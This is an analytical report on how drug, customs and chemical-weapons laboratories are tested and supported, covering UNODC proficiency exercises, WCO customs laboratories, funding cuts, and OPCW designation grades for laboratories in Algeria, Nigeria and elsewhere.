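UNODC changes the laboratories' codes in its summaries every round, so only UNODC can follow a laboratory from one round to the next. The usual argument for anonymity is that laboratories would stay away, or submit only their safest answers, if defence lawyers could cite their mistakes in court. This is plausible, and may be enough to justify anonymity in a scheme that depends on volunteers. The OPCW, however, publishes grades by name for the laboratories it tests on chemical weapons analysis.

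Anonymity makes the exercises much less useful to other governments. A customs service that receives a certificate from an unfamiliar laboratory cannot look up how that laboratory performed. The laboratory may publish its own result, as the Philippine agency did when it announced a perfect score and said it had done excellently in every round since 2010. Laboratories with bad results have no reason to do the same, so most published results are good.

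In the 2017 summary, UNODC told laboratories with false results to look for the causes and correct them, but it cannot suspend a laboratory, require it to reopen old cases or warn the courts that rely on it. A government that seizes a powder it cannot identify may ask UNODC for advice, a reference standard or training, but a national authority still has to decide whether the powder is a controlled drug, and a national court has to accept the evidence.

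### The European network

The European Union Drugs Agency, which replaced the EU's drug monitoring centre in July 2024, has a network of 63 laboratories, an average of more than two per member country. Under the agency's 2023 founding regulation, the network is meant to share data on new drugs, train forensic chemists, support quality checks and make methods more consistent. Most of these tasks overlap with UNODC's, but the agency performs them for a small group of mostly rich countries that already share much of their law.

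The EU's shared law removes two obstacles that users of UNODC's support face. Since 2001, EU rules have allowed member states to send each other drug samples for forensic analysis through named contact points and with a standard form. A small member state can therefore legally send an unfamiliar tablet to a better-equipped laboratory, whereas the researchers in Guinea-Bissau could not easily get nine samples out of the country. The EU can also add a new drug to a common list, which members must then write into national law within six months. Two members that agree on what a listed molecule is will then normally agree that it is controlled.

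Other regions could copy the sample-sharing rule fairly cheaply, because it requires an agreement and some office staff more than it requires chemists. Copying the rest would be harder. A regional network spreads the skills of its best laboratories, so it can't provide the ability to work out the structure of a new opioid if no country in the region has it. Even in Europe, each state still decides for itself whether an item is controlled.

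### The funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

The EU pays for most of its drugs agency's work from its common budget. UNODC, by contrast, gets about 95% of its funding from donors, its acting head, John Brandolino, said in March 2026 (CND Blog, *Informal NGO Dialogue with the Acting UNODC Executive Director*, 2026). Donors earmark almost all of their contributions for particular projects. The general-purpose fund, which UNODC can spend as it sees fit, made up less than 1% of its income, an official said (CND Blog, *Plenary*, 2026).

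Vindobona's *UN Drug Policy in Peril* reports that the United States used to provide more than a third of UNODC's funding. The United States cut its foreign aid drastically in 2025. In the middle of that year, Ian Tennant of GI-TOC wrote that UNODC was closing projects and that staff contracts were ending. UNODC's programme spending fell by $25.5 million, or 6.1%, in 2025.

Larger reductions followed in the 2026–2027 budget. UNODC expected its income to fall by 21.3% and its spending by 14.2% from the previous two years, according to CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs* (2025). Tennant (2026) put the planned cuts at $130 million, which fits the 14.2% figure if the earlier two-year budget was about $915 million. Because spending is due to fall by less than income, UNODC is probably drawing on money it received earlier, which it cannot do for long.

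Officials and governments disagreed about how badly the drop in donor money had affected UNODC. Britain's delegate said in December 2025 that the agency could no longer fulfil its core functions. Brandolino said three months later that the drop had not yet been as critical as at some other UN agencies. Both had an interest in their assessments, since Britain was arguing for a restructuring and Brandolino was trying to reassure partners.

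The effect on laboratory work is unclear, because these totals cover everything UNODC does, from prisons to anti-corruption work. The exercises continued in 2025, and the Philippine laboratory received its vials that October and had its marks by February. Forensic Magazine's *Tackling Drug Challenges through Global Forensic Collaboration* (2025) reports that UNODC and three partners, including the US Drug Enforcement Administration, held an online symposium for more than 1,000 forensic experts in September 2025. Posting vials and hosting video meetings are fairly cheap. Training courses and equipment for individual countries cost more and usually depend on a donor's project, so they are more likely to be cut first. Developing countries seem to expect this. Speaking for them at the December session, Kenya stressed the need for steady funding for technical assistance, equipment and technology.

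Earmarked money also affects who gets help in years when funding is good. Tennant argues that UNODC's field work follows the preferences of donors and recipient governments rather than need. Russia, for example, told the Commission in March 2026 that it gives $3 million a year for counter-narcotics work in Central Asia, Iran, Pakistan and Egypt, among other purposes. A country with a failing laboratory and no interested donor can still join the exercises, but it may get no money to correct the mistakes they reveal.

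If UNODC had to drop a round of its free proficiency exercises, the laboratories that rely on them would lose the most. They would have a gap in their records and might have trouble convincing an accreditation body or a foreign court that anyone outside had checked their work that year. A wealthy laboratory could buy a commercial proficiency test instead and keep its accreditation.

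## Customs laboratories

A customs laboratory examines goods while they are still at the port and the owner is waiting for them, and many of them turn out to be legal. Drug laboratories usually examine a powder after police have seized it.

### What the laboratory decides

Customs officers can identify most goods by looking at them or reading the paperwork. But chemical analysis is needed to reliably tell apart others, such as paracetamol, saccharin, vitamin C, potassium cyanide and piperonal (a chemical used to make ecstasy). The World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services, gives these examples in *Customs laboratories* (2015).

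Much of the laboratory's work concerns the tariff class, which sets the duty. Nearly every country takes its classes from the Harmonized System, a numbered list of goods that the WCO maintains. The duty on a blended cloth, for instance, can depend on whether cotton or synthetic fibre predominates. The laboratory also helps to decide whether goods are controlled. The WCO mentions narcotics, drug precursors, pesticides and chemical weapons as examples.

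Tariff codes can also help with controls. WCO (2017) describes a meeting at which a scientific committee considered changing the Harmonized System for chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a controlled chemical has its own code, customs software can flag every declaration that uses it. A smuggler can avoid this by declaring another code, and then only an analysis can show that the declaration is false.

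In the European Union, tax and tariff questions make up about two thirds of the work of customs laboratories, according to the European Commission. Drugs were still the largest group of samples in 2024, at 28%, followed by mineral oils at 22%, while chemicals made up 6%. These shares come from a breakdown totaling about 306,000 samples, although the Commission puts the yearly total at around 250,000. The laboratories also advise police, courts and environmental agencies. Because customs laboratories help collect duties, they are probably easier to fund than forensic ones, but they also have a reason to put fuel and alcohol ahead of rare precursors.

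The chemist often does not make the final decision. According to Albanian Customs' *Laboratori Doganor*, the laboratory in Albania certifies what type of goods a sample contains, and other customs staff then assign the tariff class. The WCO considers private laboratories and those of other ministries second best for complicated cases, because their chemists may not know customs rules.

### Ports without a laboratory

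If a field test suggests that a drum labelled as solvent contains a drug precursor, an officer at a port with no laboratory can hold the drum, release it or refuse it entry. Holding it takes up space, may break a legal limit on detention and costs the importer money. Many field alarms are false, so honest traders also lose money. Releasing the drum may put the precursor on the market. Refusing entry sends it back to the exporter or on to the next port, where the smuggler can try again, and the police lose their evidence.

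The officer can also send a sample to a distant laboratory, which lengthens the hold but means it will eventually end. Sending a sample abroad may require permits, a requirement that stopped the researchers in Guinea-Bissau.

The longer a port waits for laboratory results, the fewer consignments it can flag for testing. If a port flags two a day and each result takes five days, it will be holding about ten consignments at any time. If results take a month it will be holding about sixty, and if they take four hours it will usually be holding none. Officers who have no room for sixty consignments will flag fewer, so a slow laboratory also makes selection worse.

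For this reason, a laboratory's location can matter as much as its instruments. The WCO suggested that Ethiopia put a small laboratory in the customs warehouse at Kaliti, where about 90% of the country's imports cleared. Austria's laboratory saves time with software instead. Officers fill in an electronic request with pictures of the goods, so the chemists can see them before the sample arrives.

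### How many administrations have one

In 2015 the WCO wrote that most customs administrations had their own laboratory and that using private or other state laboratories was exceptional. It gave no number, and no worldwide count seems to be public. Customs laboratory staff from the EU and 33 of the WCO's more than 180 members attended its 2017 meeting, but this is weak evidence of how many countries have a laboratory, since many laboratories would not send anyone to Brussels.

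Coverage is much better documented in Europe. The European Commission counts 79 customs laboratories and 27 mobile ones in 25 countries, which suggests that two of the EU's 27 members have none. An older Commission page, *European Customs Laboratories*, reports 80 laboratories across all 27. The laboratories employed around 1,900 people in 2021, or about 24 each. Customs laboratories in 24 countries are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025.

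The WCO's assistance work suggests that "most" is a slight overstatement, at least for Africa. By 2015 the organization had studied whether Tanzania should create a customs laboratory, and had offered Ethiopia a choice between building one and sharing a state testing company's equipment. WCO (2024) describes a mission in Tunisia that was still working out how to set up the country's first customs laboratory.

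Equipment is a large part of the cost of starting a customs laboratory. Albania's laboratory opened in 2000 and received an EU grant of €1.2 million for instruments in 2013. The project also trained staff to use them. Running costs continue after such a grant ends.

### Regional laboratories

A country without a good laboratory could use another country's. The WCO recognises regional customs laboratories, starting with Japan's in 2014. *Regional Customs Laboratories (RCLs)* lists those of China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia, along with the EU's network. None of these is in Africa or Latin America.

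Laboratories in the World Customs Organization (WCO) network mainly provide training, rather than testing samples for neighbouring countries. When the WCO approved procedures for joining the network, *As part of the Revenue Package Phase III Action Plan* (2018) described the laboratories' role as providing information and training. The WCO's main course for 2026 had twelve places for officials from developing countries, who would spend a week in Brussels and about six weeks at a laboratory in India, Japan or South Korea. Saunders (2026), the WCO's secretary general, said the course aimed to improve chemical analysis for tariff classification. India's laboratory separately offered a two-week course with twelve places in January 2026.

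With twelve places a year, each of the WCO's more than 100 developing members could send one analyst only about once a decade. To use what they learn in the six weeks, analysts also need good instruments in their own laboratories. For an administration with no laboratory, the training is useful mainly as preparation for building one.

The EU's network comes closest to shared testing. Since December 2020 it has offered to analyse samples for WCO members using sophisticated methods, according to the European Commission. Inside Europe, a team from ten countries analyses specific samples for other member states and for candidate countries. Countries using either service must still send their samples abroad.

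### Algeria's plan

Algeria has been trying to get a customs laboratory since at least March 2020, when chemists from the Belgian and Spanish customs services spent four days at an EU-funded workshop in Algiers discussing how to set one up. WCO's *Algeria takes the first step to set up a Customs laboratory* (2020) records that the workshop covered sampling, safety, accreditation and the design of laboratories, including mobile ones.

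By February 2022 Algerian customs had drafted an action plan for a laboratory. At a second workshop, Spanish chemists assessed the plan and inspected possible sites, according to WCO's *Algeria steps up efforts to establish Customs laboratory* (2022). Algeria was still planning the building that November, when its experts toured the Dutch customs laboratory in Amsterdam, according to WCO's *Algerian experts undertake a study visit to the Dutch Customs laboratory* (2022). No announcement of an opening seems to have followed.

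Algeria has since opened other laboratories at its ports. In November 2025 the trade ministry's quality control centre began running eight laboratories in vans at eight commercial ports. In June 2026 the president ordered the trade and health ministries to set up permanent laboratories at every port and airport, according to allAfrica's *Le président de la République ordonne la mise en place de laboratoires* (2026). The prime minister opened two of these, at Algiers port and airport, on 7 November. allAfrica's *Laboratoires aux frontières* (2026) reports that the defence ministry constructed the buildings in 60 and 40 days.

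Once the president wanted laboratories to protect consumers, Algeria had two in five months, while the customs project had spent more than two years on workshops and visits. Construction was therefore never the main obstacle. The government was interested in the safety of food and other consumer goods, which are more visible to voters than precursors are.

Customs may still benefit. According to Radio Algérie's *Import Control at Ports* (2026), a trade ministry official told reporters that the vans could respond to requests from customs. Checking a batch of milk powder used to take at least five days in the ministry's fixed laboratories. Officials now say the vans take minutes, and the prime minister promised results within a few hours from the new buildings. Neither figure can apply to tests that grow bacteria, which take a day or more, but the wait has probably become much shorter.

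It is less clear whether these laboratories could identify a controlled chemical. Their published tasks include measuring protein and fat, detecting pork or alcohol in food, and looking for pesticide residues. L'Expression's *Les importations sous haute surveillance* adds counterfeit goods to the list. Pesticide chemists often use the same kinds of instruments as drug chemists, so some of the equipment might also work for identifying drugs if the staff had the right reference standards and training. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, approved an Algerian gendarmerie forensic institute to analyse samples on its behalf. Algeria therefore has chemists who can do the hardest identifications, but its arrangements depend on whether a customs officer who finds a suspicious drum can get a sample to them.

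### India and Italy in the OPCW's tests

Rich and large countries also have weaknesses, as two customs laboratories showed when they took the OPCW's proficiency tests. In these tests, a laboratory must identify chemicals related to chemical weapons in unknown samples, and an identification counts only if the laboratory's report includes enough supporting data.

India's Central Revenues Control Laboratory, which serves the country's customs service, was one of 17 regular participants in the test that ended in August 2025. It was the only one to miss the reporting deadline, and it received a failing grade, which OPCW (2025) marks with an asterisk to distinguish it from a failure for wrong identification. It is not listed among the participants in the following test. A missed deadline is weak evidence of how well the chemists can identify a molecule, but a port waiting for a result would still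 lack a timely answer. The laboratory trains analysts from other countries, and the WCO lists it as a regional laboratory.

India's weakness was limited to one laboratory. Two other Indian laboratories completed the same test with middling grades, and a defence laboratory identified all seven chemicals in the next test.

Italy's customs laboratory reported four of the seven chemicals in the August 2025 test, and the evaluators accepted two. It reported six in the test that ended in March 2026, and the evaluators accepted five. Its grade rose from D to C, on a scale where A requires all seven.

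Part of that improvement may reflect an easier test. Only two of 17 regular participants got an A in 2025, compared with 12 of 25 in 2026. Among the ten other laboratories that took both tests as regular participants, the average rose from 4.2 accepted chemicals to 5.3. Italy gained three, more than any of them, so it probably did improve. Even so, 20 of the 25 regular participants in the OPCW (2026) results did better than Italy, including the laboratory of Nigeria's food and drug agency, which had also done better than Italy in 2025.

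One of the chemicals Italy's laboratory missed in 2026 was thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in dyes and inks. The laboratory had identified it in one part of the 2025 test. The OPCW's samples are also harder to analyse than most customs samples because they simulate traces left in the environment. A customs chemist would more often receive a spoonful from a full drum, which Italy's laboratory might well identify correctly. The results are better evidence of how well the laboratory analyses traces and writes reports than of how well it would identify everyday imports.

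### Training in Africa and joint port units

The OPCW trains both officers and chemists who deal with chemicals crossing African borders. *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW, 2025), which covers the year to May 2025, describes two courses that improve chemical identification. African chemists attended a course for all regions near The Hague in November 2024, and the OPCW ran a similar one in Athens in May 2025 for laboratories that support African customs services.

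Other events were for the officers who decide what to stop. In December 2024 the OPCW, the WCO and Angola held a workshop in Luanda for customs training institutions in Portuguese-speaking countries. Training instructors can reach many more officers than training officers directly, if the instructors then change their own courses. A workshop in May 2025 covered how to prevent illegal transfers of chemicals listed in the Convention. Knowing these chemicals better mainly helps officers select shipments and question declarations, but it can also help them apply the legal definition once a chemist has identified the substance.

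Many of these officers have little law to apply. The OPCW reported that 48% of its African members had enacted relevant national legislation, and 27 members had partial legislation or had reported none. Where the Convention's lists are not part of national law, customs may have no power to seize the goods even if the analysis is correct.

The largest programme for selection is UNODC's Passenger and Cargo Control Programme, run with the WCO and INTERPOL. It sets up units at ports, airports and land borders, where officers from several agencies work together to find suspicious goods and passengers. UNODC counts 196 units (197 elsewhere in the same announcement) in 94 countries and gives them training and specialised equipment. The units made almost 5,000 seizures in 2025, 83% more than the year before.

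That is about 25 seizures per unit, or one every two weeks. The rise is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the programme added units and merged its seaport and airport branches in 2025, and traffic may have grown too. The number of seizures also doesn't show whether the units caught a greater share of illegal goods.

The port units probably offer the same kind of gain that State B got from opening more consignments in the invented example. They are least useful against unfamiliar substances, which still need a chemist. A new unit that doubles the number of consignments flagged as suspicious also doubles the laboratory's queue. A donor who pays for a unit should therefore find out where it will send its samples and how long the results will take.

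## Chemical weapons laboratories and the OPCW's tests

The OPCW uses its proficiency tests, in which the Indian and Italian customs laboratories struggled, mainly to choose designated laboratories. These are national laboratories approved to analyse samples on its behalf. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the samples can come from inspections of chemical plants and storage depots, investigations of alleged chemical attacks, and technical assistance visits to member states.

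The Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away for testing. Inspectors split the sample so that each laboratory works on the same material, and the inspected state may keep a portion. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories it used.

Splitting samples makes a false accusation much less likely. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of reporting a nerve agent that was not there, and their errors were independent, both would make this mistake in about one case in 10,000. But requiring two laboratories to agree also means missing more real traces. If each found a real trace 90% of the time, both would find it only 81% of the time. The laboratories' errors are probably not fully independent, since the same impurity can mislead two good chemists.

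The network serves the OPCW, and member states make everyday determinations themselves, so a customs officer with a suspicious drum normally has to find a chemist in their own country. Still, the tests are probably the best public evidence of which states have chemists who can identify an unfamiliar toxic chemical and prove the identification.

### How a laboratory qualifies

A laboratory in any member state can seek designation, but its government has to nominate it for the tests, which the OPCW usually holds twice a year. For the 58th test, the OPCW gave governments until 26 September to nominate laboratories, with samples due to be sent out on 24 October (OPCW, 2025).

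The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for designation. A laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard for the analysis of chemical warfare agents. It must have taken at least three of the last five tests, and its last three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B.

Each participant receives six samples, according to Forensic's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, which describes an American designated laboratory's work. Atas, who heads Türkiye's designated laboratory, explains that the samples come in two sets of three. Each set has a test sample, a blank of similar material (such as soil) with nothing added, and a control containing chemicals that the organisers use for checking. In recent tests the OPCW has graded laboratories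 on six to eight added chemicals, many of them breakdown products of warfare agents.

Laboratories must report their results within 15 days of opening the samples. A scientist at Britain's defence laboratory, quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, describes working weekends and long hours to meet the deadline. By comparison, the Philippine drug laboratory had three months to analyse UNODC's four vials.

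Each identification in a report normally needs data from two different techniques that point to the same molecule. A laboratory gets an A for identifying every chemical, a B for missing one, a C for missing more than one but identifying more than it missed, and a D for identifying fewer than half. A laboratory that reports a false positive gets an F, however many chemicals it identified correctly. A late report gets an F with an asterisk.

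Three good grades in a row are hard to get, even for a competent laboratory. The table assumes a test with seven equally difficult chemicals, independent results and no false positives. The percentages in the left-hand column are invented.

| Share of chemicals the laboratory identifies and documents | Chance of an A in one test | Chance of three grades good enough for designation |
|---|---|---|
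| 99% | 93% | 98% |
| 95% | 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 48% | 36% |
| 80% | 21% | 6% |

A laboratory that is right nine times out of ten would therefore fail to qualify about two times in three. Real tests also vary in difficulty, so the outcome depends partly on which tests a laboratory happens to take.

A designated laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it temporarily or withdraw its designation. Either way, the laboratory stops receiving samples from inspections, although it can still do some other work for the OPCW. Any participant that makes an error, designated or not, must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take another test. UNODC can only advise drug laboratories to do the same.

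Under a 2015 decision, the OPCW can award an A to a designated laboratory for a test it did not take, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024). Of the 89 grades in the March 2026 list, 16 are marked as awards of this kind. Laboratories that prepare the samples or evaluate the results for the OPCW also get an A if they do this work well.

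### Where the designated laboratories are

In March 2026 the network had 29 laboratories in 24 of the OPCW's 193 member states. Europe and Türkiye had 15, the rest of Asia had ten, the United States had two, and Australia and Brazil had one each. Brazil's army laboratory was the only one in Latin America, and Africa had none.

These figures cover laboratories that analyse environmental samples, such as soil and water. The OPCW separately designates laboratories for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, and runs separate tests for them. The tenth of these tests ended in August 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Biomedical work requires more sensitive instruments and more specialised methods, so it is probably even harder for a poor state to take up.

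Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension, so the OPCW could send samples to the other 25. Going by the published grades, the four were Japan's, Poland's, Romania's and one of India's two, because no other laboratory's last three results fall short of the rule.

The network grew until recently. OPCW (2021) listed 23 laboratories in 20 states, three of them suspended. OPCW (2023) listed 26 laboratories in 21 states as of April 2023, and all but one could take samples. By August 2024 there were 30 laboratories in 25 states, and 29 could take samples. The decline since then comes from one withdrawal and three additional suspensions. The March 2026 list seems to be the latest public one, although the 59th test was due to finish in summer 2026.

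Wealth only partly explains which countries have designated laboratories. Pakistan and Iran have them, while Canada, Denmark and Italy do not. Most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research institutes, whose work includes preparing for a chemical attack. In much of Africa, the candidates for designation are food regulators, police forensic departments and government chemists, who have to fit the tests around other work.

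### Five rounds of results

The table shows the grades of regular participants in the five tests that ended between March 2024 and March 2026. It leaves out the laboratories that helped run each test and those that took it as an ungraded trial.

| Test | Ended | Regular participants | A | B | C | D | F (false positive) | F* (late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54th | March 2024 | 27 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
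| 55th | August 2024 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 56th | March 2025 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 57th | August 2025 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 58th | March 2026 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The share of A's fell from 59% in the 54th test to 12% in the 57th, then rose to 48% in the 58th. The mix of participants affects this share, because more designated laboratories take the test that starts in autumn, so undesignated laboratories make up a larger proportion in spring. But the 57th was hard for experienced laboratories too. Of the eight regular participants that were already designated, only two, Australia's and Türkiye's, got an A.

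One chemical accounted for many of the lost A's in the 57th test. Eleven of the 16 laboratories that submitted results did not report N-methyl-N-propylethanimidamide. In the 56th test, 16 of 23 missed a similar molecule, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide, including the designated laboratories of Germany, Belgium and Spain. Both molecules contain a group of atoms also found in novichok nerve agents. In 2019 OPCW members added novichoks to the Convention's first schedule, partly as two broad families with many possible side chains, so a laboratory may never have seen the exact molecule or its breakdown products before. Even the best-funded defence laboratories seem to have difficulty with the less familiar members of these families.

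Some richer states have also done badly. Denmark's emergency management agency got a D in the 56th test. It reported four of the eight chemicals, and the evaluators accepted none of them, according to OPCW (2025). Hungary's military laboratory also got a D, in the 58th test. It reported all seven chemicals correctly, but its data were not sufficient for any of them.

Denmark and Hungary each took only one of these five tests, so they may have lacked practice. Hungary's result also shows that a laboratory can find every chemical and still fail. A hospital or a port might have been able to act on Hungary's report, but the report would be much less useful to a state that has to answer an accusation and wants to examine the proof.

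### Algeria's designation and its loss

In April 2024, Africa gained a designated laboratory for the first time since 2006, but it had lost it by March 2026. The laboratory belongs to Algeria's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology, which is part of the gendarmerie, a military police force.

The laboratory got a D in 2021 and took an ungraded test in 2022 as a trial participant. It then earned a B and two A's, identifying all six chemicals in the last test (OPCW, 2024). Germany's military research institute for chemical protection had been helping it under the OPCW's twinning programme, and the OPCW counts the designation as the project's main outcome. With Algeria on the list, every OPCW regional group had a designated laboratory. In November 2024 the institute shared the OPCW–The Hague Award, and the following February it helped to run a course in Algiers on sampling in heavily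 contaminated places.

The laboratory got a B in the 56th test in March 2025. It missed one of the eight chemicals, the same one its German mentor missed. Its last three grades were now A, A and B, the weakest combination the rule allows, so it needed an A in its next test to keep a qualifying record.

The laboratory got an F in the 57th test. It identified six of the seven chemicals with sufficient data, which would normally earn a B, but it also reported 2-(N,N-diethylamino)ethanesulfonic acid, which the evaluators classified as a false positive. Even with a B, the laboratory would not have kept its qualifying record, because an A and two B's also fall short of the rule.

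Algeria's laboratory did not take part in the 58th test and is missing from the March 2026 list. The other 29 laboratories from the August 2024 list are all still there. The OPCW does not seem to have published a note on when or why Algeria's laboratory lost its designation, and the grades alone are not enough to tell. Romania's laboratory had a D, a C and a B in its last three tests, also far below the standard, but it remains on the list, apparently under suspension.

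The German project's last training session took place in January 2025, about three months before the 57th test began. One result is too little evidence to link the F to the end of the help. The laboratory's B in the 56th test matched Germany's, and many other laboratories did worse in the 57th test than in the 56th.

An F does not exclude a laboratory permanently. Poland's military laboratory got one in 2021, followed it with two A's and a B, and was on the list in August 2024. Algeria's laboratory will probably need three new results to restore its record, because its F still counts among its recent grades. If it took both the 59th and 60th tests, that could happen after the 61st in summer 2027.

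Algeria still trains chemists from other countries. Algeria (2025) told the OPCW's annual conference that the institute would help run a course for African states on maintaining laboratory equipment.

### Nigeria and the other African candidates

The table shows how many chemicals the OPCW accepted from each African laboratory in the five tests, with the grade. A dash means the laboratory did not take part.

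| Laboratory | 54th | 55th | 56th | 57th | 58th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | 6 of 6, A | – | 7 of 8, B | 6 of 7, F | – |
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | 0 of 6, D | – | 1 of 8, D | 5 of 7, C | 6 of 7, B |
| South Africa, Protechnik | 5 of 6, B | 7 of 8, B | 5 of 8, C | withdrew | 6 of 7, B |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | – | – | – | 4 of 7, C | 5 of 7, C |
| Morocco, police | 1 of 6, D | 0 of 8, D | – | – | 7 of 7, trial |
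| Kenya, government chemist | – | 1 of 8, D | – | – | 3 of 7, trial |
| Tanzania, government chemist | – | – | – | – | 0 of 7, trial |

Nigeria's results improved mostly because its laboratory got better at producing data that satisfied the evaluators. Its chemists could already find nearly all the chemicals in 2024. In the 54th and 56th tests the laboratory reported 12 of the 14 chemicals, and the evaluators accepted only one. In the 57th and 58th it reported 13 of 14, and they accepted 11.

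Morocco's police laboratory had a similar problem. It reported all six chemicals in the 54th test and six of eight in the 55th, but only one of those 12 was accepted. Two years later, as a trial participant, it had all seven chemicals accepted. Tanzania's laboratory reported six of seven chemicals in the 58th test and had none accepted, so it may be at about the same stage as Nigeria's was in 2024.

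Kenya's laboratory needs a different kind of help. It reported four of the eight chemicals in the 55th test (OPCW, 2024) and four of seven in the 58th. It has become better at documenting what it finds, but it still finds little more than half of the chemicals. The cause could be its instruments, its sample preparation or a lack of reference chemicals, none of which a course on writing reports would fix.

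South Africa's Protechnik has the steadiest record of the group, with three B's and a C. It missed an A in the 58th test because of insufficient data on one chemical, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine. The same chemical also kept laboratories in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Romania from getting an A.

Nigeria's B in the 58th test can count as the one B that the rule allows, so its laboratory needs A's in its next two tests. The OPCW's tentative schedule (OPCW, 2025) put the end of the 59th test in summer 2026 and the meeting on the preliminary results of the 60th on 9 February 2027. The OPCW designated Algeria's laboratory about two months after the equivalent meeting in 2024, so it could designate Nigeria's around April 2027 at the earliest, if the laboratory also holds the right accreditation.

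If Nigeria's laboratory got a B in the 59th test, or did not take it, it would need A's in the 60th and 61st and could qualify around August 2027. After a C, it would have to start again and could qualify in spring 2028 at the earliest. The laboratory has not yet earned an A in any of these tests, so the later dates are more realistic.

### What the assistance has achieved

Nigeria and Kenya have had years of help from a project that the United Kingdom funds and the OPCW runs. It began in 2019 with the goal of establishing a designated laboratory in Africa (OPCW, 2024). The fourth phase supported six laboratories in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria (OPCW, 2023). The sixth phase, which ended in March 2025, supported one in each of those countries.

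Much of the project is practice. Finland's designated laboratory sends samples to the African participants and Spain's sends them to the Latin American ones. The laboratories analyse the samples, receive an evaluation of their reports and discuss the mistakes in an online workshop. Experts from Spain visited the Latin American laboratories to train staff on the equipment there, which can reveal problems that a course abroad would miss. In February 2025 two chemists each from Kenya and Nigeria trained in Helsinki, and in March two from each country went to the OPCW's own laboratory to practise for the proficiency tests.

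The timing of the training in Helsinki fits Nigeria's results well. Nigeria's chemists submitted their report for the 56th test before the training, and the evaluators accepted one chemical. The samples for the 57th test went out in April, and the evaluators accepted five, although most laboratories found that test harder. Kenya's chemists attended the same courses and improved much less, but Kenya's two results are too few to compare with confidence.

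The project has had less success in meeting its own goal. In March 2026, seven years after the start, none of the four laboratories in the sixth phase had designated status. Algeria's laboratory met the goal for a while, but the project was not supporting it by 2023.

Twinning is more intensive, because it pairs a laboratory with a more advanced one for several years. The EU pays part of the cost. OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) lists the pairs, which include Protechnik with the Dutch research organisation TNO, and Morocco's police laboratory with Lawrence Livermore in the United States. The American partnership started with an evaluation visit in November 2024, after the Moroccan laboratory scored none out of eight and before its perfect trial. Brazil's designated army laboratory was also preparing to mentor the Moroccan gendarmerie's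 laboratory, with German funding. If more laboratories from middle-income countries became mentors, the programme would depend less on a few European institutes.

Germany helped Algeria's laboratory qualify, but the laboratory then had to maintain the standard on its own. The OPCW's projects usually have an end date, even though laboratories must keep passing its tests to stay designated. A donor that wants a lasting designated laboratory in Africa might do better to support one for a decade than to help several reach the standard once.

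The OPCW also runs shorter courses for many more countries. In the year to August 2025 it held 17 laboratory courses for 209 people. At a course in Wrocław in December 2024, seven African participants learned to maintain and repair laboratory equipment, a skill that equipment donors tend to neglect. A university in Tanzania received used instruments from a German company, along with training for ten people.

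Some of the laboratories that train chemists are still trying to qualify themselves. Protechnik was due to host a two-week course for African chemists in June 2026, according to the OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for an Analytical Skills Development Course* (2026).

### Whether the grading is too strict

A government in Africa could reasonably complain that the system excludes poorer states. To qualify, a laboratory has to maintain expensive instruments, obtain rare reference chemicals, pay for an accreditation that few of its other customers need, and free its best staff for two weeks at a time. Established laboratories can receive an A for a test they skipped. If inspectors took samples in an African country, laboratories on other continents would analyse them. The government could keep its own portion, but it might have no laboratory at home that other states would believe if its results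 differed.

The main argument for strict grading is that a false positive could lead the OPCW to accuse a state wrongly. Algeria, for example, mistakenly reported a molecule that can remain when certain nerve agents related to VX break down. A close relative of that molecule appeared in the 55th test alongside VX. In a real investigation, Algeria's report would have been a sign that someone had used or made a nerve agent, and such a finding could lead to sanctions or even military strikes.

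Governments also look for ambiguities to exploit. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss designated laboratory had found signs of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that the chemical, an ingredient of BZ, came from a control sample its own laboratory had prepared. The control had worked as intended, but Russia was still able to use it in a public dispute.

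The danger of a wrong accusation justifies the F for false positives, and this rule excludes very few laboratories. Only one of the 103 graded reports across the five tests earned an F. In UNODC's 2017 exercise with urine samples, 94 laboratories produced 26 false positives. The comparison is rough, because the evaluators in the OPCW's tests set aside some unexpected chemicals as "non-scoring" instead of penalising them, and drug laboratories face no comparable public penalty. But the threat of an F probably makes chemists more careful about what they report.

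The requirement for detailed supporting data has a similar justification. It was the main obstacle for Nigeria, Hungary and Morocco's police laboratory, but an accused state would want to see those data. Relaxing the requirement would admit laboratories whose findings other governments could not check.

There is less reason to be strict about missed chemicals than about false positives. A miss can let a state that used chemical weapons escape blame, but a second laboratory may find what the first overlooked. The OPCW could therefore accept any mixture of A's and B's in a laboratory's last three tests, while still giving an F for a false positive.

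This change would have made no difference in March 2026. Each of the four suspended laboratories had a C or a D among its last three grades, so none would have met the looser standard. No African laboratory would have qualified either. South Africa's came closest, with a B, a C and a B. The looser rule might have protected Algeria's laboratory if the laboratory had avoided the false positive, since an A and two B's would then have been enough. The other African candidates were too far below the standard for a small change in the rule to help them.

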